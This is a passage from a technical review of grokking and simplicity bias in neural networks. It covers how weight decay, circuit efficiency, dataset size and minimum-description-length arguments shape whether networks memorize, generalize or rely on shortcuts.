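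A more practical reply is to defend the preference separately for each field. Photographs have statistical regularities that deep networks may be well suited to exploit, while data in tables may need a different bias. An engineer can test such a claim on held-out examples, unless a shortcut works equally well on those examples.

Sterkenburg and colleagues also consider the possibility that datasets may contain simple patterns because of how people collect and sort the data. That would explain why simple rules predict well on such datasets, but not why they should be the rules the designers intended. In Waterbirds, for example, the simple pattern that the researchers built into the images was the background.

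## How does weight decay replace memorization with a general rule?

Researchers can watch a network change from one solution to another on small arithmetic problems, because they know the intended rule and can look for it inside the network. On such problems, a network often memorizes its training examples quickly but learns the rule long after its training accuracy has reached 100%. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described this delayed jump in test accuracy and named it grokking.

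### Grokking on arithmetic tables

In modular addition, counting starts again at zero when it reaches a fixed number P, like the hours on a clock. With P = 97, 60 + 50 is 13. The sums of all P² pairs of numbers form a table. A network trains on a random part of the table and then has to fill in the rest. It receives each number as a separate symbol, so it has to learn from the sums that 61 follows 60.

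Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on addition, division and ten other operations of this kind. In their best-known run, on division with half of the table, training accuracy came close to 100% within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took nearly a million to do the same. They turned off weight decay for this run to show how long the delay can be, so weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking.

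With weight decay, the network needed less than half as many examples to learn to combine permutations, or reorderings, of five objects as it did with most other training methods. When the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the table from the training data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, removing 5% would multiply the time by between five and eight. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network memorized its training data but never generalized in the time available, even with 95% of the table.

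### The rule inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network learns when it groks modular addition in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They set P to 113 and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums, about 3,830 examples, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each epoch, or pass over the training data, was a single step. The network had no normalization layers, so the size of its weights directly affected its outputs. Its test accuracy approached 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

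The network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. It places the number a at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Counting from 0 to 113 then goes around the circle exactly k times and ends where it started, just as modular addition requires. The calculation has three steps:

1. The first layer of weights turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
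2. The middle of the network combines them into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)·cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)·sin(wₖb).
3. The last layers give each possible answer c the score cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), added up over several frequencies.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. One frequency isn't enough to single out that answer. At k = 14, an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998. But at k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

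Nanda and colleagues checked this account by editing the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Networks with other random initial weights used the same method but different frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) showed that the method is a special case of one that works for many other operations, including combining permutations. The networks in that study also consistently learned the general method, but the components they used varied with the random initial weights.

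### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to define two measures that track the two solutions separately during training. This works because the general solution uses only these frequencies, whereas the memorizing solution should be spread over all frequencies. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the outputs, so it falls as the general rule improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing the five frequencies, so it is low when memorized answers alone are enough to fit those examples.

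| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network relies less and less on memorized answers and more on the rule, although this shift is not visible in the training or test loss. The general circuit therefore forms well before test accuracy jumps. Test accuracy stays low until the network loses the memorized components, because its outputs add the scores from both solutions, and the memorizing solution's scores are misleading on sums that were not in the training data.

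The sum of squared weights falls gradually during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both phases. A run without weight decay supports this. The network never grokked and its excluded loss did not rise, so it apparently never formed the general circuit. This result may depend on the setup, since *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that grok modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weight norm grows.

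In five runs with different random initial weights, memorization always ended at around epoch 1,400, but the timing of the other two phases varied. The two measures also cannot predict the jump in advance, because researchers have to know which frequencies the finished network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that nearly all evidence of early warning signs inside networks has this limitation.

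### Why would a network give up a solution that works?

The memorizing solution already gets every training example right, so it is not obvious why training should replace it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that a network with perfect accuracy can still lower its loss by enlarging its weights. Larger weights increase the logits, the scores the network gives to the possible answers, and the weights grow until weight decay stops them.

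Suppose a network contains two circuits (internal mechanisms that turn inputs into logits), one that memorizes the training examples and one that applies a general rule. A circuit's efficiency is how strongly it can drive the right output per unit of weight norm. If the general circuit is more efficient, the network can keep the same logits with smaller weights by strengthening it and weakening the memorizing one. This lowers the weight decay penalty, so gradient descent tends to make the switch even though no training answer changes.

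According to Varma and colleagues, three conditions are enough to produce grokking:

- The general circuit works on new examples and the memorizing circuit does not.
- The general circuit is more efficient.
- The general circuit is slower to learn.

They tested this with a simulation that has almost nothing in it except the three conditions. Both circuits are fixed lookup tables, and training adjusts only their strengths, g for the general circuit and m for the memorizing one. On training examples both tables give the right answer, so its logit is g + m. On test examples the right answer gets g and a wrong answer gets m. With 113 possible answers, the quantity to minimize is

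−log[ e^(g+m) / (112 + e^(g+m)) ] + (λ′/2) · [ (g^(1/κ) · P_G)² + (m^(1/κ) · P_M)² ]

P_G and P_M are the weight norms of the two circuits at a strength of 1, so the circuit with the lower norm is more efficient. The exponent κ represents the effect of depth, because doubling all the weights in a simple ReLU network with κ layers and no biases multiplies the output by 2^κ. Varma and colleagues used κ = 1.2.

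To control the speed of learning, they made each circuit's strength the product of two numbers and let gradient descent adjust both. One number starts at zero, and the other starts at 1 for the memorizing circuit and 0.005 for the general one. Because the gradient for each number is proportional to the other, the general circuit at first grows about 40,000 times more slowly.

| Norm of general circuit | Norm of memorizing circuit | General circuit learns | Result |
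|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | more slowly | Test loss is high at first and falls later |
| 4 | 2 | more slowly | General circuit never grows, and test loss stays high |
| 1 | 2 | equally fast | Test loss falls together with training loss |

Only the first setting produces grokking. The general circuit starts growing noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaces the memorizing circuit, while the total weight norm falls. Test accuracy jumps suddenly even though the circuits change gradually, because every test prediction becomes correct as soon as g exceeds m. Varma and colleagues built the three conditions into the simulation, so it can't show that real networks meet them.

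### Why decay strength should not change the winner

The same model leads to a prediction that matters for anyone who hopes to get better solutions by raising the weight decay coefficient. The training loss depends only on the total, g + m, so the penalty alone decides how to divide that total between the two circuits. For κ below 2, Varma and colleagues prove that the best division is

g/m = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2−κ))

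In the simulation this is 2³, so the general circuit ends up eight times as strong as the memorizing one. For κ of 2 or more, only the more efficient circuit remains.

The coefficient λ′ does not appear in the formula because doubling it doubles the penalty on every possible division, so the same division still has the lowest penalty. Stronger decay lowers the total and should speed up the transfer from one circuit to the other. But once there is some weight decay, which circuit dominates should depend only on their relative efficiency, not on the strength of the decay.

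### The critical dataset size

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. When we add an example, a general circuit nearly always predicts it correctly already, so the same weights can keep producing the same logits. Its efficiency should therefore stay constant as the dataset grows. A memorizing circuit nearly always gets the new example wrong and needs extra weight norm to fit it, so its efficiency should fall.

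With only a handful of examples, memorizing them should take less weight norm than computing a rule. Memorizing takes more norm as examples are added, and Varma and colleagues call the point where the two take the same amount the critical dataset size. Weight decay favors memorization below that size and the rule above it. This is the description-length argument against lookup tables again, with weight norm in place of bits. The argument doesn't help choose between two rules that both fit every new example, because more data doesn't increase the norm either rule needs.

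The critical size depends on the size of the table. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with P = 401, where 10% of the table is about 16,000 sums, more than the entire table for P = 113. Networks trained on that 10% memorized the sums and never generalized, while networks trained on 20% learned the rule immediately. The critical size also seems to depend on the size of the network. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that larger models reached near-perfect accuracy with less data.

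### Testing the theory

Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them on one-layer transformers much like those of Nanda and colleagues, mostly using addition modulo 113.

They first measured efficiency, meaning how much weight norm a network needs to produce a given logit. They trained networks on random labels to get ones that only memorize. To get networks that only use the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks whose logits came almost entirely from the trigonometric method. As predicted, the weight norm needed for a given logit rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks and stayed the same in the general ones. However, efficiency varied a lot between runs, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the general ones. Memorizing real sums may also take less weight norm than memorizing random labels, because a + b and b + a have the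 same answer in real sums, so a network can store them as a single fact.

A more surprising prediction was that grokking should also run backward, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. If a network that has learned the rule continues training on a dataset below the critical size, memorization becomes the more efficient solution, and weight decay should favor a return to memorizing. They trained networks on the full table until test accuracy reached 100%, then continued training on between 390 and 1,494 of the same examples. On the smallest datasets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. Test accuracy shifted from high to low within a narrow range of dataset sizes.

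This is good evidence for the theory because the network lost the rule even though the rule fitted every remaining example. Fine-tuning a model on a small dataset with weight decay could in principle cause the same loss, although nobody has shown this for large models with these experiments.

The prediction about decay strength also held. When Varma and colleagues repeated the ungrokking runs with different weight decay coefficients, the curves of test accuracy against dataset size were nearly identical. They then tried nine other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and on most of them the dataset size at which test accuracy collapsed did not depend on weight decay.

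Finally, Varma and colleagues looked for networks that only partly generalize. Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might keep both and reach only middling test accuracy. Their theory allows this outcome, called semi-grokking, but does not guarantee it, since one circuit could also take over completely. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least 6 clearly ended in semi-grokking, including one that settled at 83% test accuracy. Many others paused at a middling level before generalizing fully. One run with 1,532 training examples stayed near 55% for about 10 million epochs, and then its weight norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the rule.

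The semi-grokking runs also show a weakness in the idea of a single critical size. One run that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that started from the full rule ended at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplified concept, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

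### Does stronger decay only speed up the switch?

Many experiments confirm that stronger weight decay makes grokking faster. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive the delay from how fast decay shrinks the weights. With learning rate α and weight decay λ, each step removes a fraction αλ of every weight, so up to a constant factor

delay ≈ (1/αλ) · log( ‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖² )

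where θ_mem are the weights just after memorization and θ_post the weights after grokking. The squared norm was 7.5 to 28.5 times larger after memorization in their networks. With α = 0.001 and λ = 1, that gives a delay on the order of 2,000 to 3,400 steps, and ten times the decay should make it ten times shorter. The inverse relationship fitted their measurements closely. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived the same dependence on αλ for linear models and also observed it in modular addition.

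Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found a weaker effect in a wider range of settings. Across 297 networks that grokked, the total time to generalize was proportional to λ^(−0.64), where λ is the weight decay. Increasing the weight decay tenfold cut this time to about a quarter, as did doubling the training data.

Decay strength may affect whether a network generalizes, not just how quickly. In Kataria's experiments, nearly all networks grokked with a weight decay of 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did with 0.1. Kataria conjectures that the memorizing solution is stable below some threshold of weight decay. With P = 53, where 30% of the table is only about 840 sums, Nanda and colleagues found that networks never generalized with a weight decay of 1 but did with 5. They suggest that so few sums are easy to memorize, so it takes stronger decay to favor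 the rule. If they are right, decay strength affects which solution the network learns, contrary to the theory.

The other possibility is that the networks with weak decay needed more time. Kataria stopped after 150,000 steps. Nanda and colleagues ran their main experiment for 40,000 epochs, and in that time their networks with P = 113 also failed to generalize from 20% of the table, about 2,550 examples. Varma and colleagues, with almost the same network and settings, saw one generalize from 1,532 examples after about 18 million epochs. So a network that still memorizes after 40,000 epochs may generalize later. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that grokking was only delayed in experiments where holding the weight norm high had seemed to prevent it.

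The ungrokking test avoids this problem to some extent, because ungrokking is much faster than grokking on small datasets. But the test starts from a network that already has the rule, so it shows that decay strength hardly affects whether the network keeps the rule, which is not quite the same as whether the network would learn it. The prediction also holds only up to a certain decay strength, beyond which the network can't fit the training data with either circuit.

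The prediction seems roughly right for modular addition if training lasts long enough. Training time is limited, though, so strong decay may still produce the general rule where weak decay leaves a lookup table. Below the critical dataset size, raising the weight decay coefficient should not help, and the network needs more data instead.

These experiments also differ greatly from training large language models, which have normalization layers and train on most of their text only once or a few times. Barez and colleagues note that no study has shown that the quantitative results on grokking apply to large-scale pretraining. Varma and colleagues expect circuits in realistic models to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. They do not expect the clear gap that makes the switch so abrupt in arithmetic, where the network learns an inefficient lookup table quickly and an efficient rule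 slowly.

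## Is weight decay the cause of delayed generalization?

The circuit-efficiency explanation of grokking relies on weight decay, because only decay pushes a network that already fits every example toward a solution with smaller weights. But some networks generalize late without any decay, and a few do so while their weights grow. Weight decay might still determine which solution a network moves toward, how fast it gets there, or whether it stays there.

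### Learning to add from one sum

The clearest case for weight decay as the cause comes from a model with two weights. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) trained the model ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2, with squared error as the loss. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example, but only (1, 1) adds every pair of numbers correctly.

Training started at (−1, 1). Both inputs in the example equal 1, so the loss gradient always changes both weights by the same amount, and after about ten steps they were near (0, 2). A model with these weights doubles the second number and ignores the first, so for 3 + 4 it gives 8. Without weight decay it would stay there, since the loss and its gradient are both zero. An L2 penalty of λ′(w₁² + w₂²) keeps shrinking the gap between the weights:

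w₂ − w₁ = 2 · e^(−2λ′t)

Here t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Within a few hundred steps the weights came close to (1, 1), the point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 with the smallest norm. Halving λ′ doubles the time this takes. Each weight ends at 2/(2 + λ′), which is 0.95 for λ′ = 0.1, so the finished model slightly underestimates every sum.

The smallest weights give the right rule here because addition treats both inputs alike. If the designers had wanted the model to double the second number, it would have learned to do so after ten steps, and weight decay would then have replaced that rule with addition.

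In a large network, the weight settings with zero loss usually form a curved surface instead of a line. Musat proved that close to this surface the loss gradient is perpendicular to it. The loss therefore only holds the weights near the surface, and weight decay alone moves them along it. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a similar result. With very weak decay λ, training first follows the path it would take without decay. After a time of about 1/λ, the weights start to drift along the surface in the direction that lowers their norm fastest:

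dθ/dt = −λ · (the part of θ that points along the surface)

The drift ends where no small move along the surface lowers the norm further, which may not be the smallest norm overall.

Boursier and colleagues illustrated this by filling in a 20 × 20 table of rank 3 from half of its entries. Their model was a product of two matrices and could have a rank of up to 10. The training error fell to nearly zero almost at once, while the error on the hidden entries stayed high. Much later, all but three of the product's stretching factors decayed to zero, and the model recovered the true table. The representation cost of a two-layer linear network is the sum of those factors, so this outcome is expected.

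Neither proof guarantees better accuracy on new examples. The one by Boursier and colleagues also doesn't cover classifiers that can fit all their training examples under cross-entropy, because without decay their weights grow forever, so it doesn't apply to the usual experiments on modular addition. Musat tested the idea on small networks that learned modular addition with a squared-error loss. The networks' weight updates were most closely aligned with the norm-minimizing direction during the delayed improvement on new examples.

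### Late generalization without decay

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. The network memorized the training examples first and generalized later, and its weight norm rose during training. The same happened in a regression task, where a network had to predict the square of a weighted sum of its inputs.

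In their explanation, a network can fit its training data while its features, the quantities it computes internally, barely change from their random starting values. This happens when tiny changes to the weights change the output a lot. The network then behaves like a linear model built on random features. Researchers call this lazy training. In the regression task with m inputs, a lazy network needs on the order of m² examples to generalize, whereas a network that adapts its features needs on the order of m. With a dataset between these sizes, the network first fits the examples lazily and generalizes later, once its features have changed.

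Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes training lazier. Kumar and colleagues found that a larger constant lengthened the delay and that a small enough one removed it, even in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. They think large initial weights are associated with grokking because such weights also make training lazy.

The regression example appears to contradict Boursier and colleagues, who know of no way for grokking to occur in regression without weight decay. The disagreement may depend on what counts as fitting the data. Gradient descent without decay stops once the training loss is exactly zero. But Kumar and colleagues describe the early fit as imperfect, so a small gradient remained and could still change the features. With cross-entropy, some gradient always remains, which would explain why classifiers can grok without decay. Boursier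 and colleagues report that the transition in such cases tends to come much later and be less sharp.

*When Data Falls Short* offers weaker evidence against weight decay as the cause than its conclusions suggest. With ordinary training on 30% of the table for addition modulo 107 and no weight decay, its networks did not generalize within 15,000 steps. The networks that did generalize without decay learned to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher, a network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. With a teacher, even 20% of the table was enough, although ordinary training on that much data failed with or without decay. A network can therefore represent the general rule while its weight norm grows, but these runs don't show that it would learn the rule from the labels alone.

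### When the smallest norm is the wrong solution

Drifting toward a small norm helps only if the general rule has a small norm. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) studied a problem where the general rule does not have a small norm. A linear model has to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 weighted sums of those numbers. Many lists match the sums.

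A smaller case shows why an L2 penalty selects the wrong weights. Suppose the data require that w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, and the true weights are (0, 1). Among the weights that satisfy this equation, (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest sum of squares, because a squared penalty favors spreading the total over both weights. The L1 penalty |w₁| + |w₂| is 1.2 there, but reaches its minimum of 1 at the true weights.

With a weak L1 penalty, Notsawo and colleagues observed ordinary grokking, in which the model matched the 30 sums early and recovered the list of 100 numbers much later. With an L2 penalty and large initial weights, the error on the list also dropped abruptly after a delay, but it leveled off far from zero. They proved that no strength of L2 penalty can recover the part of the list that the sums leave undetermined. When the 30 sums are random, that part averages 70% of the list's squared length. A sudden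 late drop in test error therefore doesn't prove that a model has found the intended rule.

Notsawo and colleagues also proved that the inverse relationship between delay and penalty strength extends beyond weight decay to a broad class of penalties. On modular addition, networks grokked with an L1 penalty and with a penalty on the sum of each weight matrix's singular values. With the L1 penalty, the networks generalized even though the L2 norm of their weights increased. Weight decay is therefore one of several penalties that lead networks to the general rule on this task.

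The failure on the sparse list also depends on the architecture. In that problem, each number in the list is a single weight. If each number were instead the product of two weights, an L2 penalty on those weights would act as an L1 penalty on their product, for the same reason that weight decay favors few active units in a two-layer ReLU network. Boursier and colleagues studied networks of this kind and found that weight decay moves them toward sparse solutions.

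### Holding the weight norm fixed

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues manipulated the norm directly. They trained two-layer networks on 40% of the addition problems modulo 59. Without intervention, the networks generalized when the norm of their weight matrices had fallen to about 54.6. To intervene, they let a network memorize its examples, then rescaled all its weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6. The table gives the median number of steps until test accuracy reached 90%.

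| Norm relative to its usual value | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalized at every norm, so the norm doesn't have to reach a particular value first. But the delay grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling with each 10% increase, up to 1.25 times the usual norm. Rescaling the weights only once changed the time to generalize by no more than about 15%, because the norm soon returned to its normal course.

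Rescaling all weights to a fixed norm cancels the uniform shrinkage from weight decay, but it still constrains the weights. A network with a fixed norm can lower its loss only by producing better outputs with the same norm, which favors the more efficient circuit. The experiment shows that the network can generalize without its norm falling, although the limit on the norm may be what leads it to the rule.

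Normalization layers weakened the effect, as expected if they cancel the scale of the weights before them. In a one-layer attention model without normalization, holding the norm 15% above its usual value raised the median time to generalization from 6,608 to 73,966 steps. With normalization, holding any one group of weights at a high norm delayed generalization by at most a factor of about two. The strong relationship between norm and delay may therefore not carry over to large language models.

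### Removing decay after the network has generalized

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) tested whether a network needs weight decay to keep a rule it has already learned. A small transformer read strings of parentheses and had to output how many were still open at each position. It trained on only 50 strings with a weight decay of 1 until it generalized. Xu then continued training from that point with different amounts of decay.

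| Weight decay from then on | Test accuracy | Final weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 17.7 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 98.2% | 15.3 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 14.3 |

Without decay, the weight norm ended up more than two and a half times as large as with unchanged decay, but accuracy was less than one percentage point lower. The network evidently did not need small weights to retain the rule. Changing the decay mainly changed how the network stored the number of open parentheses. A linear model could predict this number from the internal activity almost perfectly after Xu removed decay, and less well under stronger decay.

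Xu concludes that weight decay drives compression after grokking rather than generalization. The removal test fits this conclusion, but the earlier part of training does not. Across four kinds of task, all 24 of Xu's runs with weight decay generalized and none of the 24 without it did. These networks seem to have needed weight decay to find the rule in the available time, but not to retain it afterward.

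Results may differ with much longer training. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy rose late, peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. A weight decay of 0.01 made the fall much smaller. The circuit efficiency theory doesn't predict this collapse, because the training set never shrank and there was no decay to favor one circuit over another.

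Decay doesn't reliably prevent such losses either. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained 20 networks on modular addition for 20,000 epochs with decay on throughout, and four of them lost the general rule. All five networks with the weakest decay, 0.1, kept it. There were too few runs per setting to establish that strong decay makes the rule less stable, but the results don't support the idea that more decay protects it.

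### The usable range of weight decay

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, varied the strength of weight decay in networks trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. The results below are for a four-layer network without attention, trained with SGD. The delay is the average number of steps between memorizing and generalizing in the runs that did both.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Average delay in steps |
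|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | memorized only |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | failed to memorize |

Within the usable range, increasing weight decay tenfold shortened the delay almost ninefold, close to the inverse relationship in the proofs. Doubling the best setting kept the network from fitting even its training data.

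A transformer trained with AdamW did best at a weight decay of 5, the highest value Manir and Rupa tried. This is 5,000 times the best value for the other network, but much of the difference comes from the learning rates. Each step shrinks the weights by the decay times the learning rate, which at the best settings is 0.5% for the transformer and 0.003% for the other network, a factor of about 170.

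Verma found that a wide range of weight decays worked for a four-layer transformer trained on half the table. Nearly all networks generalized with a decay between 0.1 and 2, and the time they took fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 across that range. At 10, all attention heads settled into identical patterns and the network failed. The usable range also depends on model size. A decay of 1 worked well for a transformer with 0.8 million weights but made one with 85 million weights collapse.

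Kataria ran the broadest of these sweeps, with 384 combinations of task, network width, data, learning rate α and decay λ. Besides the effects of decay and data, the fitted formula includes two smaller ones:

time to generalize ∝ width^(−0.27) · data^(−2.04) · α^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

Doubling the width reduces the time by only about 17%, while raising the learning rate tenfold cuts it to about a third. The exponent for decay may be too close to zero because the fit leaves out the 59 runs that did not generalize in time. These runs were more common with weak decay, so some of the longest delays are missing from the data.

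Several of these researchers report a threshold for generalization, but they measure different things:

| Source | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Manir and Rupa | Root mean square of the weights when test accuracy reaches 99% | 0.016–0.025 for width 512, 0.070 for width 256 |
| Truong and colleagues | Norm of the weight matrices when test accuracy reaches 90% | 42–67, depending on the size of the table |
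| Kataria | Norm when test accuracy reaches 95%, divided by the norm at memorization | about 0.3–0.5 |
| Kataria | Decay above which nearly all networks generalize | about 1 |
| Verma | Decay at which half of the networks generalize | about 0.016 |

Manir and Rupa interpret their value as a norm below which the general solution becomes accessible. They base this on one run per setting, and Truong and colleagues' experiments count against it, since networks generalized with the norm held well above its usual value. The norm at which networks generalize also depends on the decay strength. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, it was about 63 with a decay of 0.3 and 49 with a decay of 3. These norms are better treated as a record of how large the weights were when the network generalized than as a condition for generalizing.

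The two thresholds for decay strength differ by a factor of about 60, partly because one marks near certainty and the other even odds. Both depend on how long training lasts, since doubling the number of steps should roughly halve the weakest decay that works before training ends. Longer training probably won't change the upper end of the usable range much, because there the penalty on the weights outweighs the benefit of fitting the data.

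### Direction, speed or maintenance?

The best-supported claim is that weight decay affects how soon a network generalizes. In several architectures, stronger decay generally led to earlier generalization until it became too strong. The proofs also help explain why, because they show that once a network fits its data, it moves toward smaller weights at a rate proportional to the decay strength λ.

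Weight decay also directs the drift toward small weights, which is not always toward generalization. The two directions coincide on modular addition, the task behind most of this evidence, but differ in the sparse-list problem. Nobody can tell in advance which case a realistic task resembles without knowing the norm of the intended rule.

There is little evidence that weight decay helps a network keep a rule it has already learned. Xu's removal test, which covers one task, suggests that decay is unnecessary for this, but the late collapses suggest that it might matter in extremely long training. All of these networks are tiny by current standards, and the largest, with 85 million weights, failed at a decay strength that worked for a smaller one. Strengthening weight decay within the usable range should produce a low-norm solution sooner, but this helps only if that solution is the intended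 one.

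## When two rules fit the data, does stronger simplicity pressure pick the shortcut?

In the arithmetic experiments, the intended rule only had to be simpler than a lookup table, which gets longer with every example. A shortcut doesn't grow this way and is often simpler than the intended rule, so a simplicity penalty is less likely to rule it out.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

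In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features predict the label and one is clearly the simplest. In the best-known dataset, each image combines a handwritten digit from MNIST with a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a zero with a car and the other pairs a one with a truck, so a network can classify the images by the digit, the photograph or both.

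To find out which part a network used, they shuffled either the digits or the photographs among the test images. Four standard image networks still separated the classes perfectly when the photographs were shuffled, but did no better than chance when the digits were. The photographs were informative enough on their own, since one of the four architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained only on them.

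In other datasets, each example was a list of numbers instead of an image. A single threshold on one of these numbers separated the classes. Along each of the other numbers, the two classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds. The networks used only the number that needed one threshold, even when the list included 249 of the five-band numbers.

The networks kept using the simplest feature even when it was less reliable than the complex ones. In one test, the single-threshold feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each seven-band feature could give 100%. The networks scored about 95% on new examples, and their accuracy fell to chance when Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple feature. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training examples, so they had also memorized most of the exceptions to the simple rule. When the data didn't contain the simple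 feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and made no mistakes.

Weight decay can't be the main cause of this behavior, because the usual L2 coefficient in the experiments with lists of numbers was only 0.0000005. The datasets are also artificial, which makes their features much easier to identify because a researcher put them there. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the use of artificial datasets to the lack of a general definition of a feature.

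### How the amount of data changes the preferred rule

Marty and colleagues use the MDL principle to predict when a network will give up a shortcut. In their account, a learner chooses the rule with the smallest expected description length, which is, apart from a constant,

K + N · D

K is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and N is the number of training examples. D is the average number of excess bits per label, meaning bits beyond those that the best possible predictions would need. With few examples K matters most, so a crude rule can have the shortest total. As N grows, D matters more. A complex rule 2 overtakes a simpler rule 1 at

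N = (K₂ − K₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

The account involves three kinds of rule. A shortcut has a small K and a large D, while the robust rule, which holds under all conditions, has a larger K and a smaller D. An environment-specific rule, which identifies where an example came from and applies the correlations that hold there, has the largest K and the smallest D. For bird photographs, such a rule might guess "duck" when it recognizes a particular camera whose owner mostly photographed ducks, and it can fail on photographs from a new source. As the dataset grows, a learner should therefore move from the shortcut to the robust rule, and then to the environment-specific rule.

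The experiments use a version of Colored MNIST in which a network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The images come from two environments, one with green low digits and red high digits, and the other with the colors reversed. Some experiments add a watermark, a column of 32 pixels whose pattern comes from a set used only in that image's environment.

In the first experiment, three quarters of the images came from one environment and there was no watermark. Color therefore predicted 75% of the labels, and the shape of the digit predicted all of them. In the second, the environments were equally common, so color was useless by itself. Because 15% of the labels were wrong, any rule based on shape could predict at most 85% of them. Each environment had 50 watermarks, and a network that memorized all 100 could identify the environment and then use the color to predict every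 label, including the wrong ones.

To predict the switches, Marty and colleagues estimated K with prequential coding, based on how quickly a network learned each feature when no other feature was informative. They estimated D from the loss on held-out images. They then trained networks on datasets of many sizes and recorded the size at which shuffling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other. The networks switched from relying on color to relying on shape in the first experiment, and from shape to watermarks in the second. Across experiments with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

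The agreement is impressive, but "simple" here means quick to learn. The estimates of K come from networks with the same architecture, so the result shows that how fast a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it uses when they compete. A rule with a short program might still be slow to learn. The test also covered only small networks and cleanly separable features. The networks shifted gradually, although the theory predicts a sudden switch.

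Shah and colleagues' results are hard to explain if K measures program length. Their simple but unreliable feature left 10% of the labels completely uncertain, which is 0.1 excess bits per example. If that dataset had 40,000 examples, like its noise-free counterpart, a seven-band rule would have saved about 4,000 bits. Describing the rule's six thresholds surely takes far fewer bits than that, yet the networks still relied on the simple feature. Either such a rule is very long in a code suited to neural networks, or training didn't find the shortest total description.

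### Adding a stronger penalty

Marty and colleagues did not vary the strength of the simplicity pressure. Their weight decay was always 0.0001, which with their learning rate shrinks the weights by about one part in ten million per step. To see what stronger pressure should do, we can multiply the model bits by a factor β. This extension is not in their paper, and their experiments do not test it:

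β · K + N · D

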